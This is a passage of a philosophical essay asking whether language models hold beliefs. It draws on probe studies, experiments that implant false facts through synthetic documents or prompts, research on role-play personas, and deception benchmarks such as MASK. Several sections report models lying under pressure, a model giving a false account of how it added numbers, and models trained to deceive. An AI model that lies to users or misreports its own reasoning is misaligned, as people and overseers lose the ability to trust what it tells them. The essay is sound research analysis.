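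Friedman and Duede point out that models would be very unlike our own minds if they had a truth direction that they used only in a small range of cases, or not at all. That would be strange if both directions were supposed to be beliefs, but P might be only a step towards working out whether the whole sentence is true.

Uniformity is also a matter of degree. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on five types of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth. Probes trained on one type generally worked on the others, but failed on lies told to please the user. Probes trained on all the types and lies together performed well, so there was a shared direction that the narrower probes had missed. Other directions were specific to one type or shared by only some types.

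Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. The "heads" are attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens. They found that large models did well on accuracy, and that pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. They conclude that models can have beliefs on undemanding versions of functionalism. Moderate coherence doesn't count against this, because nobody's beliefs are perfectly coherent.

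To show that a direction represents what a model believes and not just what is true, researchers need cases in which the model is wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) looks at when models take back their own answers. Models internally represented the answers they stood by as correct and the ones they retracted as incorrect, even when they were wrong about this. Steering a model towards "correct" made it less likely to retract an answer, while steering it towards "incorrect" made it much more likely to. Models steered towards "incorrect" also tended to add information about the answer, such as the person's birthplace, instead of stopping, somewhat as people do when they begin to doubt what they have just said.

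### Giving a model a false belief

Researchers can also create the mistakes themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make language models believe 24 falsehoods, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

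- Prompting: they put a persuasive case for the false claim in the model's instructions.
- Editing: they directly changed the weights that seemed to store the relevant fact.
- Training on synthetic documents: they had another model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and so on that took the claim for granted, and trained the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that merely repeats this when asked may not believe it. So Slocum and colleagues also had models write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to use common sense. They had a second model argue against the claim over several turns.

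Editing worked badly throughout. Prompted models used the false claims in many tasks, but often gave them up under pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents used them just as widely and usually defended them, except for the most absurd ones. Making such a model reason for longer before answering had little effect. Slocum and colleagues also tried telling a model to pretend a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning, which suggests that the models trained on documents weren't just pretending. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the same issue about the characters that models play.

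The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could also pick the law out as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Elga and Rayo could describe this inconsistency with a table that has one row for solving problems and another for criticising texts. Saying only whether the model believes the law would leave out most of what we would want to know.

Slocum and colleagues then tested the models' internal states with a standard truth probe, which they had trained on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. In both the prompted models and those trained on documents, the probe usually classified the implanted false claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false. So a prompt can change a truth probe's output even when the model will abandon the claim as soon as someone challenges it.

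In a harder test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. But when the model had learned the falsehoods from documents, the probes missed all the ones about events after its original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

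A model may still believe an implanted claim even when a probe can pick it out. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe relied partly on how normal a text seemed, so it may have detected the style of the documents rather than disbelief. Similarly, a brain scan showing that you had learned something from a tabloid wouldn't show that you doubted it.

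Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe anything written in a special slot in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in the slot each time, and tested it on new facts. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the slot. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When a user pushed back, the model was less likely to stick to a fact than a model trained on documents about that fact alone.

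The figure of 0.09 may exaggerate the change. When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always cited its source. But someone can believe the news and still say "according to the news". So part of the increase shows that the model stopped citing its source, not that it began to believe the false fact.

Sutradhar and Roger's internal measurements are more informative. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they push the model towards. In the original model, false facts brought up words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, false facts in the slot brought up such words no more often than true ones did. This counts against the idea that the model was privately rejecting what it had read. But it doesn't show that the model believed it, since a barrister can take her client's innocence for granted during a trial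 without thinking "false" and without believing that he is innocent.

### 36 + 59

A model can have a true belief about an answer and still give a false account of how it got there. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a model with simpler components that imitate how those parts turn inputs into outputs. Far fewer components are active at once than in the original model, so researchers can follow how one affects another. The results are reliable only to the extent that the components behave like the parts they replace.

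The researchers found two main paths. One produced a rough estimate of the total, around 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

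It's still reasonable to say that the model believes 36 + 59 = 95, provided that it gives this answer reliably and uses it in other tasks. As with Priya, Leo and Hana, who all got 45, we can't infer the method from the belief. We can't infer it from the model's explanation either, and the two methods can go wrong in different ways. Take 42 + 34 = 76. A child who uses the school method can't go wrong by forgetting to carry, because there is nothing to carry. But if the model's estimate were too high, at 82, it would answer 86, because that is the closest number to 82 ending in 6.

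It is also unclear whether the model believes its own explanation. It may just be repeating how people explain sums, in which case "I carried the 1" is little evidence of what it believes about itself. Or it may have a false belief about how it works, like the shoppers who thought they had chosen a pair of stockings for its colour. To find out, we could ask it to predict which sums it will get wrong and see whether it names the ones with the most carrying. Freedman and Toni (2026) studied a related problem in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had models choose between two options and say which feature had mattered most, to find out whether the models were merely imitating rationales or whether some systematic structure lay behind their choices.

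### Do we have to look inside?

Chalmers thinks researchers should aim to describe a model's inner workings in terms of its attitudes to propositions. In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), he proposes a "thought log", a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers likely. A truth probe can help us judge whether a model takes a sentence someone has chosen, such as "Paris is in France", to be true, but it can't list what the model is thinking about, as a thought log would.

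Probing may also find only the concepts that researchers look for. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then used probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But as Friedman and Duede point out, researchers get very different results if they describe the game in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Likewise, "true" could be only an approximate description of what a language model tracks.

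Goldstein and Levinstein use the Othello model as one of their main examples in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They argue that language models meet the conditions of each of the leading theories of representation. In their view, models have states that carry information about the world, help cause their output, support familiar patterns of reasoning and share the structure of what they represent. Training also selects those states, somewhat as evolution does. If that is right, language models have the kind of history that Nora's double in the swamp lacked, so Millikan's theory doesn't rule them out as it does her.

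But Goldstein and Levinstein think belief requires stable dispositions to act as well as representations. They find suggestive evidence of these dispositions in how models play games, but call the evidence as a whole inconclusive. Their requirement raises a fair worry about some of the experiments with probes. When Marks and Tegmark made a model answer "False" instead of "True", they changed what it asserted. Passing the umbrella test would be stronger evidence of belief, because the representation would have to affect a decision about something else. Slocum and colleagues came closer to this test with the oven code and budget estimates, although they changed the model's training rather than a particular inner state.

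Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we should start with what language models can plainly do, such as answer questions and make suggestions, rather than with their internal states. In "Going Whole Hog" (2025), they argue from these abilities that the models have beliefs and desires. If they are right, probes might show *how* a model believes something, but we don't need probes to know that it does.

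Block's machine is a problem for this argument, because it seems to answer questions too. Cappelen and Dever could say that the machine has beliefs, which few people would accept. Or they could say that it doesn't really answer questions, but then we have to know something about how a system works before we can say that it answers them. Millière and Buckner note that language models aren't machines of this kind, since the models produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. That is a good reason to take the models' answers seriously, but it comes partly from studying what is inside them.

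### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede have a different objection to relying on probes. A model might accept a claim without believing it, as the barrister accepts that her client is innocent. What she accepts affects what she says, applies to many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, or she will lose the case. A state in a language model could therefore do well on most or all of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and still be an acceptance. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models show that this is a practical problem. The models used false claims in many tasks, and a standard probe classified those claims as true, but the models often dropped them under questioning.

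According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers tell belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and what is at stake. Researchers could do the same with a model. Suppose that a model plans routes for a delivery firm, and researchers have found a direction that seems to represent whether it takes the bridge on Mill Road to be open. They could change one thing at a time:

| What the researchers change | If the direction represents belief | If it represents acceptance |
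|---|---|---|
| The evidence: a picture from this morning replaces last year's notice | The reading rises | The reading may not change |
| The stakes: the van is carrying urgent medicine instead of a parcel | The reading stays the same | The reading may fall |
| The instructions: "For planning purposes, assume the bridge is open" | The reading stays the same | The reading rises |

The researchers couldn't infer the model's degree of belief just from the route it chose. A sensible driver who is 90% sure that the bridge is open might risk it with a parcel but not with the medicine, though she is equally sure both times. Smolin and Wilder's method would help because it separates a model's degree of belief from how confident it must be before it acts. The researchers could estimate the degree of belief from decisions with many different stakes, then check whether the probe's reading follows that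 estimate or the decisions.

Next, they could push the activations towards "closed" and ask the model other questions, such as how long a fire engine would take to reach the far side of the river or whether a cyclist should go that way. If the direction represents a belief, these answers should change along with the delivery routes. If the model had only accepted for planning purposes that the bridge was open, the push should mostly affect the routes.

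But if the routes were all that changed, the model might still have a belief that it uses in one kind of task and not in another, as Lewis used one belief on the street and another on the train. The researchers could check this by changing the stakes while keeping the task and its wording the same. A fragmented belief should not change, because the cues that make it available are the same, but an acceptance might change. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes alone could settle such questions, and this experiment does depend mostly on how the situations are chosen, much as Krakauer and colleagues recommended for neuroscience. But if the probe's reading changed with the evidence in every task, and not with the stakes or the instructions, it would be hard to maintain that the model had merely accepted that the bridge was open.

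## Who holds the belief when a model's answers change with its role or context?

Conflicting answers show that a believer is inconsistent only if the same believer gave both, and with a language model it isn't obvious what the believer is. For example, a courier might tell a model that the bridge on Mill Road reopened this morning, and the model plans a route across it. At the same moment, in a separate conversation with the same model, a cyclist says she has just seen barriers on the bridge, and the model plans a route that avoids it. If two clerks had given these answers, they would disagree without either being inconsistent, but a single clerk who gave both at once would have contradicted herself.

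### The weights or the conversation?

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), rejects one candidate, the trained model itself as defined by its weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list three of his reasons. A model is abstract and exists whether or not anyone is running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, though whatever we're talking to seems to learn things. It also behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

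The computers that run the model are no better as candidates for the believer. A company may process a user's first message in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, while each computer serves many other users. If the computers were the believers, the courier could talk to three of them in five minutes, and one of the three might also be talking to the cyclist.

This suggests that the believer is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which computers run it. Philosophers call this a virtual instance. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example by passing a hard question to a model that reasons for longer, and Chalmers wants to say that the user is still talking to the same thing. He therefore chooses the thread as the believer. A thread is a series of instances in which each receives the transcript so far from the one before,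 and the transcript works as a kind of memory.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a service could switch models after every word. He expects that two companies' models taking turns this way would still write coherent replies, though he hasn't tried it. If he's right, an interpretationist could attribute beliefs to the pair, since doing so would still help to predict the replies. A representationalist would have more trouble, because she would need to find a state that lasts from one word to the next.

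### What lasts from one word to the next

Jonathan Birch thinks there is nothing suitable to hold the belief. A language model runs through all its layers again for each token, and according to him, only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one run to the next. He concludes that a persisting conversational partner is an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that models also store intermediate results for every token and draw on them when processing later tokens, through links they call attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can draw on 64,000 of these links. The number alone doesn't show that they are anything like memories or intentions, but one example gives some evidence that they are. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, and it then wrote "His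 hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have had to compute its own intermediate results from the transcript, and might have aimed for "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a second mind takes over when the model changes, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

When a conversation moves to another server, companies usually don't transfer the stored results, because this is expensive. Instead, the same model recomputes them from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin think this does no harm, since the same weights produce nearly identical results. But Birch could say that this proves his point, because the transcript and the weights are enough to recreate everything else. The best reply is that an intention can direct what a model writes next even if someone could work out that intention from other information.

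### Playing a part

A model can also change character within a conversation. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed describing chatbots as playing roles, so that we can use ordinary psychological words for the character without crediting the network with human qualities it lacks. They applied this to apparent deception. If a model playing a spy says he has never been to Moscow, we needn't conclude that the model is trying to fool anyone.

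Anthropic gives the example of a model continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model has to track what each character believes, as a novelist does, but nobody would say that the model itself has contradictory beliefs about David's plans.

The helpful assistant that most chatbots present by default is a less clear case. Chalmers holds that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than role-playing it. As *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* recounts, Jack Lindsey replied with the example of a model continuing a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth. It would be odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, but it seems to produce his words in much the same way as the assistant's. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026)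 defend the view that characters can have beliefs and other mental states, against Birch's view that users merely project them.

Beckmann and Butlin separate personas from passing roles. They define a persona as a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, which can recur in different conversations. They rely partly on a study by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and recorded the models' activations. In one model, four directions in activation space accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The main direction in all three models ran from assistant-like roles, such as librarian and teacher, to ghosts and demons. A long conversation about consciousness can push a model away from the assistant role until it says that it is conscious. Chalmers, who often gets emails about such characters, calls them "Aura".

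Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had taken on the character Aura. They edited the stored results for the model's own earlier words, pushing them towards the assistant character, but left the text unchanged. They then asked the model ten times who it was. The unedited version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited version always called itself a "language model". So two runs with the same transcript and the same weights can differ in character, though here only because the researchers intervened. They describe the result as preliminary.

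They think a persona could be the believer in either of two ways. The believer might be one persona in one conversation, so that a new believer appears when the assistant turns into Aura. Or it might be the set of mechanisms that produces a persona wherever it appears, so that the courier and the cyclist were both talking to the same assistant. The candidates count believers differently:

| Candidate | Courier's and cyclist's conversations | One conversation in which the assistant becomes Aura |
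|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer | One believer |
| One running conversation | Two | One |
| A persona in one conversation | Two | Two |
| A persona across conversations | One | Two |

The second column supports the view that the running conversation holds the belief, because Aura remembers what the assistant learned. If the courier's assistant turned into Aura, it could still tell him that the bridge was open. Beckmann and Butlin admit that it's awkward for a new believer to begin with someone else's beliefs. They compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories and is usually considered to have been the same person.

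If the believer is a persona that persists across conversations, the assistant believes both that the bridge is open and that it's closed. Beckmann and Butlin answer that this is no stranger than a person believing one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday, since different experiences explain the different beliefs. But on Tuesday a person can remember Monday and correct herself. Neither of the assistant's conversations has access to the other, so its beliefs are divided even more deeply than Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, which he eventually put together. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that a mechanism can repeatedly produce the same disposition without making what it produces one lasting subject.

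### One case, five trains of thought

Smolin and Wilder found a way to measure how much a model's degree of belief depends on the particular conversation. They used 30 cases from each of their three domains, and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2:

1. They asked the model to reason about a case, such as how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, without asking for a number. They did this five times and so got five different passages of reasoning.
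2. They continued each passage five times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 25 probabilities for each case.
3. They calculated how much of the variation among the 25 depended on which passage came first.

The measure for this last step is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between passages / (variance between passages + variance within passages)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two passages about a player. After the first, half its reports are 20% and half are 40%. After the second, half are 40% and half are 60%. The two averages, 30% and 50%, are each 10 points from the overall average of 40%, so the variance between passages is 10² = 100. Each report is also 10 points from the average for its own passage, so the variance within passages is also 100. The intraclass correlation is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. It would be 1 if the passage fully determined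 the report and 0 if the passage made no difference.

Smolin and Wilder typically got about 0.5. This doesn't show how far apart the reports were, because reports ranging only from 29% to 31% could give the same figure. They therefore also used the model's reports to predict its decisions, and its decisions to predict its reports. The predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when the reports and decisions followed the same passage, but they were usually still better than chance when the passages were different but about the same case.

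If the weights hold the belief, they either give one player several different probabilities at once or have only a rough opinion, which each passage makes more precise. The success of predictions across passages supports the second option. But that success could also come from the cases themselves, since two strangers who read the same medical notes tend to agree about who is ill. To find out how much the shared weights contribute, we would need to compare the model with a different one reading the same cases.

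If each running conversation is a believer, it makes sense that different passages lead to different estimates. The other half of the variation is harder to explain, because reports differ even when the preceding text is identical. Perhaps the model's degree of belief is vague, so its answer is 30% one time and 35% the next, as a person's might be if they thought "about a third".

Changes of persona probably don't explain the variation, because the task didn't require a new character. If the believer is the assistant across conversations, it holds conflicting estimates at the same time, just as it does about the bridge. But this doesn't prove that there are many believers, since one doctor might also reach different estimates after thinking through the same notes on two different days.

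### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

Darwin's contemporaries thought that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, and a model playing Darwin will say that it does. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether playing such a role changes what the model internally represents as true or only what it says.

A truth probe's reading for the aether might change only because the role confuses the model about everything. The researchers therefore compared "era-believed" claims, which the character would have accepted, with "era-false" claims on similar topics, which the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false today. There were 120 claims of each kind for each of 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and five general types from a period.

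The researchers induced the characters in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They described the character in a prompt, supplied up to 32 facts about the character's life, trained the model on 300 answers in character, or used a deeper form of character training. The deeper training used a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trained the model on descriptions of itself as that character. When the character was only described in a prompt, the model identified itself as that character every time.

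All the methods raised era-believed claims relative to era-false ones on the truth probe, and prompts and training on answers did so for all 15 characters. So the role had some effect inside the model. But the era-believed claims still didn't score like true ones. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, they scored 0.43 after training on answers, while true claims that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. Training had added only 0.05, so the era-believed claims must have scored about 0.38 before it.

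The researchers also tested behaviour. They put a false claim into the model's own earlier reply, told it that many experts disagreed, and checked whether it defended the claim. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. For comparison, they included a model with emergent misalignment, which means that narrow training on bad behaviour had made it malicious in general:

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
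|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because the misaligned model was tested on different claims, including denials of historical atrocities. But the first two rows still show that two models can both sound like Darwin while one is much more committed to its answers.

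A functionalist can easily explain why ordinary role-play has only a shallow effect. Beliefs normally come from evidence, and an instruction to be Darwin isn't evidence that there is an aether. By contrast, when Slocum and colleagues gave a model a persuasive case for a false claim, the probe usually classified the claim as true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) also reports large changes, after researchers gave the model Gemma ready-made conversations, including one in which a chatbot talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma's representations of general facts stayed much the same, but on questions related to the conversation, its representations came to favour the false answers. A conversation that keeps asserting something may affect a model more than a brief instruction about whom to play.

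### When is a false answer a lie?

People lie when they say something they don't believe, usually to make someone else believe it. To tell whether a model is lying, we therefore need to know what it believes, not just whether its answer is wrong.

Ren and colleagues designed *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They pressure a model to say something false, for instance by casting it as a publicist with something to hide. They also ask it about the same fact in several ways under neutral conditions. If the neutral answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief and counts a contrary answer under pressure as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, it attributes no belief and so counts no lie. Ren and colleagues found that leading models often lied under pressure, and that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

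It's sensible not to accuse a model of lying when it has no settled view. But the method assumes that the same believer answered the neutral questions and spoke under pressure. This is true if the believer is the weights, or a single persona present in all the conversations. If each conversation is a separate believer, the neutral answers show only what a similar believer thinks. They may still be good evidence, as long as neither conversation contains information that the other lacks. Otherwise, two answers can contradict each other without either being a lie, as the model's answers to the courier and the cyclist do.

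*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes this problem and two others. A prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts its answer elsewhere may be honest. A prompt can also lead a model to play a deceptive character, as some of the examples in MASK may do, and then it's unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone. Finally, some deception is unplanned. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet only because whining has got it into the garden before. Similarly, a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

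Researchers at Google DeepMind consider several ways around these problems. One is to look for statements that a model believes to be false and ignore its intentions. Others are to read the reasoning it writes before answering, or to train models to deceive so that researchers know in advance which ones do it. The first method still requires knowing what the model believes. With a model trained to deceive, we still have to ask whether it has a plan or a habit, as with Alice. The researchers think such methods help but don't solve the problem.

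### Can she swim in the watch?

Suppose a shop tells a language model to play Max, an enthusiastic salesman, and gives it the manual for a new watch. According to the manual, the watch can survive rain but not swimming. A customer asks if she can swim in it, and Max says, "Absolutely." When the shop removes Max from the instructions but leaves the manual, the model answers no. By MASK's method, Max's answer looks like a lie. But the watch came out after training, so the weights can't have held a standing belief about it, and any belief about it must have formed in the conversation.

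On a functional account, we should find out what else the supposed belief leads Max to do there. We could ask him to pack a bag for the customer's diving holiday and to tell the repair department which faults to expect. If he packs the watch and predicts no water damage, that is evidence that he believes it's waterproof, perhaps because he misread the manual. If he packs the watch but warns the repair department to expect flooded watches, he probably doesn't believe what he told the customer.

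On a mechanistic account, we also have to find out what produced the answers. Researchers could look for a representation of the watch as waterproof, change it, and see whether Max's answers change. There are at least three possible results:

| Max's other answers | What produces them | Functional verdict | Mechanistic verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fit a waterproof watch | A representation of the watch as waterproof | Believes it | Believes it |
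| Some predict water damage | A representation of the watch as not waterproof, which the role overrides only in front of customers | Doesn't believe it | Doesn't believe it |
| All fit a waterproof watch | A representation of what Max would say, alongside one of the watch as not waterproof | Believes it | Doesn't believe it |

The accounts disagree about the third row. A functionalist can test Max before deciding by showing him a video of the watch filling with water. If he still packs it for divers, his answers don't respond to evidence as beliefs should, and she can agree that he is only playing a part. If he changes all his answers, the state that guides them does nearly everything a belief does, and she will say that he believed the watch was waterproof until he saw the video. A defender of the mechanistic account can insist that the model was working out what Max would think and had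 its own view all along.

They might both be right if they are talking about different believers. On a persona view, Max could have made an honest mistake even though the network that produced him also represented the watch correctly. For that, Max would need a stable set of beliefs and not just a sales manner. The study of Darwin suggests that a short instruction usually gives a model only the manner.

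In the second row, the accounts agree that Max doesn't believe what he says, but he might be lying or performing. An actor who plays a doctor isn't lying when he tells another actor that she has a week to live, because the audience knows it's a play. The customer doesn't know that Max is playing a part, so his answer could mislead her just as badly as a lie. To find out whether he intends to mislead her, we could make it obvious that the trick won't work, as an owner might with the whining dog. If the customer reads the warning aloud from the manual and Max still tells her to go swimming, he is more likely to be following his role than trying to deceive her.
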